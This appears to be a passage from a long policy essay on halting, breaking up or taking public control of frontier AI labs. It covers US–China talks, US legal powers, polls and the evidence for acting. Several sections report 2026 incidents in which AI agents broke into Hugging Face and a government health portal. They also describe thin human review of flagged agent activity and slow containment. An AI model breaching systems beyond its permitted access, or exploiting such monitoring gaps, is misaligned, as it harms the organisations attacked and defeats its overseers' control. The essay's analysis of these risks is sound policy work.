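An American halt on its own would stop most of the leading labs at once. It would also remove the pressure that American labs put on one another, and leave Chinese labs without a faster rival to imitate. But it would not bind the Chinese labs, which might need only seven months to catch up, on Epoch's figure. A unilateral halt therefore makes most sense if it is short, perhaps while governments negotiate. Casar and Sanders want to impose theirs before there is a deal, so governments would have roughly as long to negotiate as the American lead lasts.

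A halt by the United States and its allies could last longer, because the allies make things that China can't yet replace. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. If they all refused to supply Chinese AI developers, those developers could keep training on the chips they had but would find it hard to get more. They would still make progress through better algorithms.

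Barnett wants export controls on chipmaking equipment so that only a few countries can make AI chips. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, a drawback he rather understates. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy under licence, and Bessent thinks this is because they are trying to develop their own. Trump said of blocking sales, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." If China succeeded, the allies would lose control over its chip supply, and inspectors would have a second supply chain to watch.

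Export controls also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety could look like from Beijing's side while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but that would be a bad deal for America if the inspections didn't work.

Only a treaty with China would cover both countries that lead in AI. Barnett thinks it could also cover most others, because both countries would bring their allies. The Soviet weapons scientists who cheated for 17 years are a good reason to insist on inspections. Washington and Moscow later accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties on nuclear arms, although neither trusted the other. In the worst case, Barnett suggests, countries could switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors check that the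 chips have no power. This would make cheating difficult, but it would also prevent countries from using the chips for medicine or office work.

He admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept inspections like these today. They might change their minds if they came to fear a race to catastrophe, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis.

### Where the talks with Beijing stand

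The US and Chinese governments are a long way from a treaty. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that they had just held a first dialogue on AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, they agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". This is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general.

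Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI in its official account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

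The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this. According to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement is wider than the one Joe Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it would not stop a lab in either country from training any model.

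On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were going to do "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". He had previously opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and he gave no details or timetable. The two may discuss the guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. As of early December, public reports describe no agreed limit on training, chips or capability.

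Even the warning channel would take preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. He suggests starting with agents that break into systems in either country. The channel would help with incidents like those at Hugging Face and at an Australian government health portal, which an OpenAI agent breached, but only if the lab noticed in time and told its own government.

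Chinese officials talk about control and cooperation more than about limits. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants AI to stay under human control and has called for "globally applicable rules and standards", Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security has asked for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. None of these statements proposes a halt or a ceiling on capability.

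The response to Amodei's essay was colder. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing may be rejecting the export controls in Amodei's plan rather than the slower pace, and American negotiators could find out by discussing the two separately. So far there is little public evidence that China would agree to stop, or that anyone in Washington has asked it to.

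### Does the objection apply to break-ups and public control?

The objection that a rival country would pull ahead applies much less to break-ups, because the successor companies would keep working. American patenting rose after the Bell System was divided, for example. Dividing an AI company would probably delay its work by months while it reorganised, which matters when the lead over China is about seven months. Theft may be the bigger danger, since every successor with a copy of the weights would be another target for Chinese spies.

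A break-up could also make a later halt harder to enforce. Barnett wants chips to stay with a small number of large owners, whom inspectors can find. Separating a cloud business from a lab wouldn't change that, but dividing the cloud businesses would give inspectors more companies to inspect.

Pacing is more vulnerable to the objection than a break-up is. If a 90-day wait cut the number of new American models by a third, the largest effect calculated earlier, and Chinese labs did not slow down, a seven-month American lead would last 21 months. That falls within the year or two that Amodei says safety research needs.

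The effect of public control would depend on what officials did with it. A government that took over the labs to beat China could pool their chips and might well speed up their work, though some engineers would leave. A government that used its shares to delay new models would face the same Chinese competition as one that delayed them by law. Public control might also make a treaty harder to verify. Washington could open a private company's data centre to foreign inspectors fairly easily, but it would be far more reluctant to open a secret national project, and Beijing would have the same reservations about its own.

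## Who would have the power to decide

No single American institution could impose every policy in this debate. The institutions with the broadest powers tend to act the most slowly, and the people who could stop a training run immediately have the most to lose by doing so.

| Who | What they could order | How fast | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | A ban, licences, a separation rule, a tax | Weeks to years | Filibuster, veto, courts |
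| The president | Export limits, priority for military orders, a seizure if a law allows it | A day | Courts, Congress, the next president |
| Federal competition and consumer agencies | Settlements; a break-up only after winning a case | Months to years | Courts, the White House |
| Federal courts | A break-up, a penalty, a stop to an unlawful policy | Days for a temporary order, years for a break-up | Appeals; they must wait for a case |
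| States | Safety rules, lawsuits, loss of a company's charter | Months to years | Federal law |
| A lab's directors | A pause or closure at their own lab | Hours | Investors, staff, courts |
| The European Commission | Fines, removal of a model from the EU market | Months | EU courts, American pressure |
| The UN Security Council | Duties that bind every member country | Days | A veto by any of five countries |
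| Voters | Local limits on data centres, new officials | The next election | Courts, higher levels of government |

### Congress

AI companies do business across state lines, so Congress can regulate them under its constitutional power over interstate commerce. Congress can act quickly. A 2024 bill that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose its American users became law seven weeks after it was introduced.

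Most bills take far longer, because they need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster and the president can veto them. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but not by enough to override a veto by President Trump on their own. *A Political Shakeup* (2026), a summary of the results by the law firm Akin, counted 237 Democratic seats in the House with 51 races undecided. Winning all 51 would have given Democrats 288 seats, two short of the 290 needed for an override. They would also need 67 votes in the Senate. A halt that Trump opposed would therefore need Republican support.

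Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature, so from January 2027 Democrats will be able to demand documents and testimony from the labs. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Rep. Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person to do.

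None of these proposals would dissolve or divide a lab. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and taxes, so the new Congress will probably do much more to learn about the labs than to change them. Its best chance of enacting a measure may be to attach it to a defence or spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto.

### The president

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills when steelworkers were about to strike. The owners sued at once, and less than eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The mills went back to their owners, and the steelworkers then struck for more than seven weeks.

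The majority held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress, and that Truman had it from neither. Lawyers today rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when Congress had refused. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes and decided against it, which put Truman in the weakest position.

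A president who seized a lab today would look for a statute to justify it. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, clearly lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. Lawyers dispute whether it also lets the government make a company supply something it doesn't sell, such as a model without its usual safeguards. If Congress considered and rejected such a power, the president's position might be weaker than if Congress had never considered it.

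Presidents can avoid much of this by bargaining, because a company that has agreed to a deal is unlikely to challenge it in court. In 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for federal grants, many of which the government had already promised.

Presidents can also decline to enforce a law. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, and Trump then postponed enforcing it for the rest of the year. A Congress that passed a halt over his veto would still depend on his officials to carry it out.

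Trump's main body for AI policy is the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the Force coordinates federal work on AI so that America "continues to lead", and must report within 120 days on the risks, the opportunities and the government's role. The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027. Any binding order would have to come from an agency or official with legal authority, because the Force is not a regulator.

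Trump has also told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows it. This may confuse voters about what a ban on superintelligence would cover, but it would not extend such a ban to ChatGPT, because a bill can define the word for itself.

### The agencies

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is the most serious federal inquiry into the labs. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and concerns unfair and deceptive practices, probably including harm from rogue AI systems. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing material (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). As of 1 October, it had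 not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled an FTC case by agreeing to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC could ask a frontier lab to delete model weights on similar grounds, but the lab would be much larger than Everalbum and would fight rather than settle. The agency could not ban large training runs just because it considered them dangerous. In 2022 the Supreme Court confirmed that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make decisions of such economic importance.

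The FTC is also not very independent of the White House. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and its chairman, Ferguson, is a member of the Super Intelligence Force.

The Justice Department has its own task force, announced on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. It is instructed both to protect America's lead in AI and to prevent misuse by foreign governments, criminals and companies, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge a leading American lab might first have to tell officials who are also responsible for protecting that lead.

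### States and directors

States charter American companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have Delaware charters. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court there to revoke a charter a company has abused, though states almost never do this to large working businesses. The threat of legal action is more useful. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments that its nonprofit parent would keep control of the board and that a safety committee could stop a release.

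Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws. National Law Review expects state AI laws to survive the new Congress, because most Democratic proposals would let states set stricter rules than the federal government. But the Justice Department's task force has taken over the work of an earlier group that the administration created to challenge state AI laws.

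A lab's directors can act faster than any government, but they may be unable to make a decision last even when they have the legal power to take it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Trump nevertheless trusts the companies to watch themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he said after the White House accord that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

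### Brussels and the United Nations

Unlike the American agencies, the European Commission has a law written for general-purpose AI models, the EU's AI Act, which it has been able to enforce against their developers since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with revenue of $68 billion a year could be fined up to about $2 billion.

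The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would probably have done little about the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A lab could also keep a dangerous model for its own use without offering it to Europeans. The Commission can't stop a lab in California from training a model, though it can make that model much less profitable.

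The UN Security Council could in principle order every country to halt AI development. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto such an order, as can Russia, Britain and France. A treaty would also need both American and Chinese agreement, and two-thirds of the US senators present would have to vote for it.

### Dissolving a lab for breaking a ban

If Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and a lab secretly trained a forbidden model, it is close to settled that the lab's Delaware charter would not protect it from dissolution. In 1935 Congress ordered the break-up of sprawling electricity holding companies, under a clause that opponents called the "death sentence", and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld orders dissolving two of them. Those orders were meant to reorganise an industry, however, whereas dissolving the lab would punish a crime.

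The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named people or groups without a trial. A general ban that prosecutors enforce in court should not count as one, but a law that dissolved OpenAI by name for the Hugging Face attack probably would. Congress also can't make past conduct a crime. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on attainder protects companies, but lower courts have generally assumed that it does. An appeals court rejected ByteDance's attainder claim partly because the company could sell TikTok instead of closing it, an option that a lab facing dissolution would not have.

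Its lawyers would probably do better by attacking the definition of superintelligence. A criminal law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The phrase "exceeds human performance across most domains" is too vague for that, unlike a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and a judge might refuse to send an engineer to prison for 20 years for violating it.

Shareholders would want compensation for the ban itself. When Kansas outlawed alcohol in the 1880s, a brewer's property lost three-quarters of its value, and the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. In 2002 the Court ruled that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. These cases favour a government that limits what a lab may do with its chips, but a government that took the chips for its own use would normally have to pay for them.

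Lawyers also disagree about whether publishing code or model weights is protected speech. A ban that covered research papers would be much harder to defend on free speech grounds than one that covered only training runs.

### Separating a cloud company from its lab

A court can't split a company merely because it is big. In a monopoly case, the government must show that the company dominates a market and that it gained or kept its position by unlawfully excluding rivals. In the best-known guide to dominance, Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1945 that 90% of a market was enough, 60% doubtful and 33% too little. Even Amazon's share of the cloud market is below 33%, so the government would have to persuade a judge that the relevant market was much narrower, perhaps the rental of chips for training frontier models. The companies would contest that definition for years.

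Merger law is more promising for challenging the cloud companies' shares in independent labs. The Clayton Act forbids buying shares if doing so may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer isn't a monopolist. The government can challenge a purchase decades later. The chemical company du Pont bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and sold it paint and fabric. The government sued in 1949, the Supreme Court found a violation in 1957, and in 1961 it ordered du Pont to sell its shares.

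Microsoft likewise owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing. But du Pont's rivals had trouble selling to General Motors, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic now buy computing from several suppliers. The Clayton Act also exempts shares bought only as an investment. People disagree about whether these stakes reduce competition, and the agencies have not yet taken the question to court.

Google DeepMind would be harder to separate from its parent company. Google bought DeepMind, then a small London lab, in 2014 and merged it with its own AI researchers in 2023. A judge who wanted to undo the purchase would have trouble deciding which parts of the combined lab to split off.

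Congress could avoid nearly all these arguments by writing a general rule. In 1933 the Glass–Steagall Act gave banks a year to choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities, and nobody had to prove that any of them had broken the law. A similar rule for cloud and AI businesses would be legally sound if it gave owners time to sell and let them keep the proceeds.

### Taking half of a lab's shares

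If the government takes existing shares, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay what they are worth. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading. Half the company would cost $650 billion at that price, roughly an eighth of what the federal government collects in a year. Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate the labs without payment would almost certainly fail in court.

The Sanders levy tries to avoid this by taxing companies in newly issued shares. Governments don't compensate people for taxes, so the plan depends almost entirely on whether judges would regard the levy as a tax. Opponents could cite a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on a price-support programme under which officials demanded 47% of raisin growers' crops one year. The court held that this was a taking that required payment. Supporters could reply that no one's shares change hands under the levy and that Congress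 has wide freedom in designing taxes. Still, the levy's demand for half of a particular asset looks similar enough to the raisin programme to be a problem for them.

The Constitution also requires "direct" taxes, such as a tax on owning land, to be divided among the states by population. That would be unworkable for a levy on companies concentrated in a few places. Supporters would call the levy a tax on doing business, a kind of tax the Court upheld in 1911. In 2024 the Court avoided deciding whether Congress can tax holdings of wealth, so the answer is uncertain. OpenAI's reported offer of 5% raises neither problem, as long as the companies are really free to refuse.

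### Experts or voters?

An institution can have the legal power to decide without having a good claim to it. People who favour expert control point out that voters can't tell whether a test would detect a deceptive model, and that politicians may overreact to one frightening accident. Amodei's proposals reflect this view, since they would have an agency choose the capability levels at which a lab must stop.

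But most of the people with the best understanding of frontier models work for the labs, and many own shares in them. Experts also have no special knowledge of how much danger other people should accept in return for better medicine. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control AI. Sanders makes the same complaint more broadly. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that people throughout the world "must determine that future".

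It would be reasonable for experts to estimate the risks and for the public to decide which ones to accept. The Superintelligence Statement proposes something similar, since it would lift its prohibition only with both scientific agreement and public support. In practice the two roles overlap, because choosing which risks to study is part of deciding which ones to accept.

### What the polls asked

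In an AP-NORC Center poll published in October 2026, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Respondents to the poll also rated how important it was for the government to pursue various goals. About 80% rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and nearly as many gave protecting workers one of those ratings. Most did the same for economic growth, and about half did for promoting innovation. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so their answers don't show which goals they would give up for others.

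In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In another 2025 poll, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% includes both groups, so only some of them supported a permanent ban.

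So most Americans want AI development to be slower and safer, but these answers are as compatible with Amodei's waiting period as with Sanders's ban. None of the questions was about breaking up Google or taking shares in Anthropic.

Voters have made binding decisions about data centres. In November most local measures to restrict them passed, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. Twenty-one of the successful ones were in Ohio, and they ranged from bans to zoning rules. The institute accepts that communities should decide such things but opposes turning their votes into a national ban. It has a point, because someone who doesn't want a data centre next door may not mind one in another state.

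### The Cambridge review board

Ordinary people can do more than answer quick poll questions. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at the second-highest of four safety levels, and some of its biologists objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge and a longtime opponent of the university, held public hearings. In July the city council asked for a three-month pause in the riskier experiments, and it later extended the pause.

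The city manager then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom did recombinant DNA research. They included a structural engineer, a doctor, a businessman who sold heating oil and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board spent roughly 100 hours on the question over about four months. It heard from scientists on both sides and held a mock trial in which the two sides questioned each other.

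In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions. Laboratories would have to check their bacteria for unexpected resistance to antibiotics, for example, and a city committee would supervise the work. The council turned the recommendations into law in February. Unlike the federal guidelines, the law also bound private companies. Cambridge still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

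The board's members understood enough to add sensible precautions, and they gave neither Harvard nor its fiercest critics everything they wanted. This is good evidence that non-experts can judge a technical dispute if they have time and can question the experts. It is weaker evidence that they would judge a great danger correctly, because recombinant DNA probably never was very dangerous. The board was also not fully democratic, because an official chose its members and people across the river in Boston had no say, although germs could have reached them too.

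A similar board for AI would need access to unreleased models and to the labs' records of incidents, which companies guard far more closely than Harvard guarded its building plans. It would also need the labs to wait during its review. The Cambridge pause lasted seven months, and in that time a lab might replace the model under review. Harvard had little to lose by waiting, and it complied even though the council had only requested the pause.

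## What evidence would justify acting

The Cambridge review board had to decide whether one laboratory would be safe enough, whereas people judging the AI industry are choosing among several remedies, each of which needs different evidence.

To justify breaking up an AI company, a government has to show that the company has market power, meaning it can shut out rivals or overcharge customers. To justify halting frontier AI development, it has to show that the technology is dangerous and that a halt would reduce the danger. To justify a takeover, it has to show a security or public need that contracts, taxes and ordinary rules can't meet.

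Evidence for one remedy doesn't necessarily support another. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a thousand companies, OpenAI still might not dominate any market. The ruling that Google monopolised search is not evidence that Gemini is dangerous. The 18,000 security problems that Anthropic says it has fixed are a good argument for strict security rules, but Congress can write those without the government taking a stake in the company. Evidence for one remedy may even weaken the case for another. A close race between five labs alarms people who want a halt, but a lab accused of monopoly would cite the same race in its defence.

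### The evidence dilemma

Evidence of danger is the hardest to get in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio led and more than 100 experts helped to write, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. According to a passage reprinted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2026), a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin adds that acting on limited evidence could hold back innovation.

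Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so neither side can claim its endorsement. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full control over the content.

A partial solution is for governments to prepare now so that they can act later. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper from the research organisation RAND that recommends this for the United States because so much about the next few years is unknown. Barnett adds that slowing, steering and halting AI require largely the same monitoring, so governments can start building it before they choose among the three. But someone still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act.

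### Who has to prove what

When evidence is thin, whoever has the burden of proof usually loses. Barnett and Scher put that burden on developers, because they think nobody should build AI that could cause extinction without "justified confidence in a positive outcome". Adam Thierer puts it on those who want to restrict a technology. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

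Under American law, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals, the burden of proof long fell on the government. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products. Nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer, but in 1991 a court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

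Both standards work badly for superintelligence. A drug company can test a medicine on a few thousand volunteers, but there is no equivalent trial for a system more capable than the people testing it. Barnett and Scher's standard might therefore amount to a permanent ban, while Thierer's might be impossible to meet until the harm had happened.

It would be fairer to divide the burden of proof. The labs have nearly all the information about their own models, so they should have to show that their controls work. A government that wants a halt should have to show that a halt would make people safer, which depends on treaties and enforcement that no lab controls.

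### What the 2026 incidents show

The attack on Hugging Face is the most thoroughly checked evidence of real danger. OpenAI published an account, and METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. The evidence for many of the later incidents comes mainly from what the companies have chosen to disclose.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) classifies this year's incidents as "bounded" loss of control, which is less severe than strict loss of control. Bounded events could do great damage, but people can still contain them, perhaps at great cost. The paper comes from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and it counts incidents at all the leading companies.

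The September incident at OpenAI shows that containment can be weak even when monitoring software and human reviewers respond quickly. A monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

People also review very little AI activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that those 50 are at most one in a million of all the records. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

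All this easily justifies rules on testing and monitoring. It is much weaker evidence for a halt, because the labs could still switch the agents off. The incidents should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but they don't show by how much.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic rates AI's part in its research on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved its work. OpenAI uses a different measure. In November its research organisation was using 5.7 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

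These are the companies' own figures, and they measure quantity better than quality. For example, an agent that spent a week on a useless experiment would raise OpenAI's number.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside check so far. It found that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, based partly on benchmark scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that figure very uncertain, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from quick, informal polls and because one person's faster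 work doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

The assessment has serious limits:

- It covers only Anthropic.
- The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement.
- Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful before publication.

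Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. It is reasonable to withhold the details from competitors for that reason, but not from a government inspector.

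METR takes no payment for such work, although the labs give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

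There is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one lab. This matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix problems, but the danger doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the speed.

### Could the acceleration run away?

In an intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI so fast that years of progress would take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published in September, makes the fullest recent case that one is possible. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity. Outsiders can check much of the argument, because the calculations are public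 and use mostly published estimates.

The paper first estimates how much research AI could do. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, a model that spent up to a working day on a research task used about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, once models match the best human researchers, the chips could do the work of about 20 million such researchers. The figure could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. All these estimates assume that such models would cost no more to run than today's.

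Even 20 million researchers might make slow progress if the easy discoveries were used up. Progress accelerates only if better AI adds research capacity faster than new discoveries get harder. Chan and colleagues express this comparison as a ratio, called the returns to research effort. Above 1, progress accelerates, and below 1, it fades. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

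At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and AI would then be improving ten times as fast as it is now.

The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and that nobody runs short of computing power or data. Two of the three estimates have 90% intervals that extend below 1, so the data are also consistent with progress that fades. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably makes the ratio look too high. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all this and add that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do.

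Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion, in which growth heads towards infinity at a particular date, is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, because the time between generations of AI would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Amodei's waiting period would rule out that kind of growth if labs couldn't evade it, which makes the wait look more useful than Lifland's estimate of a few months' delay suggests. It might not prevent milder growth that is still faster than exponential.

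The paper is decent evidence that an intelligence explosion is possible. It doesn't estimate how likely one is, and an explosion wouldn't necessarily end in catastrophe. Chan and colleagues ask governments to require reporting, develop ways to slow automated research and prepare emergency plans, but they don't call for an immediate halt.

The paper also warns that an intelligence explosion could turn one company's small lead into a decisive one. That would worry people who want break-ups because of market power, as well as those concerned about danger. But a court deciding whether a company has a monopoly looks for evidence about an existing market, not a forecast.

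### What forecasts are worth

Paul Christiano is a safety researcher who long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. In September he said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His warning, like Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, is a personal judgement. A change of mind by a relative optimist is more informative than another warning from a pessimist. But "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%, and a government might reasonably act only on the higher figure.

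Outsiders can at least check forecasts of how fast AI will progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. His underestimate is a reason to take fast scenarios more seriously, but it doesn't show who is good at predicting catastrophes, because nobody has a record of predicting those.

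### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how much evidence of danger a halt needs. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a halt, *r* the share of that risk the halt would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened, and *C* the cost of the halt. The halt is worth it if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 years of world output, and a halt would remove a fifth of the risk and cost half a year of output. Then *p* × 0.2 × 100 must be more than 0.5, so *p* must exceed 2.5%. At the lower end of Hinton's range, the halt would save an average of two years of output, four times its cost. (Apart from Hinton's estimate, these numbers are invented.)

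Other assumptions lead to very different answers:

| Assumption | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|
| The original example | 2.5% |
| The halt removes 2% of the risk instead of 20% | 25% |
| The halt costs five years of output instead of half a year | 25% |
| The catastrophe costs 1,000 years of output instead of 100 | 0.25% |
| A reporting rule removes 1% of the risk and costs a thousandth of a year | 0.1% |

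The last row shows why a government can require reports on much weaker evidence than it needs for a halt. The row above it shows a danger in this reasoning, because someone who counts many future generations can make *L* so large that almost any *p* justifies almost any halt. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the numbers are speculation, and putting them in a formula doesn't make them less speculative. The formula can still show which number two people disagree about.

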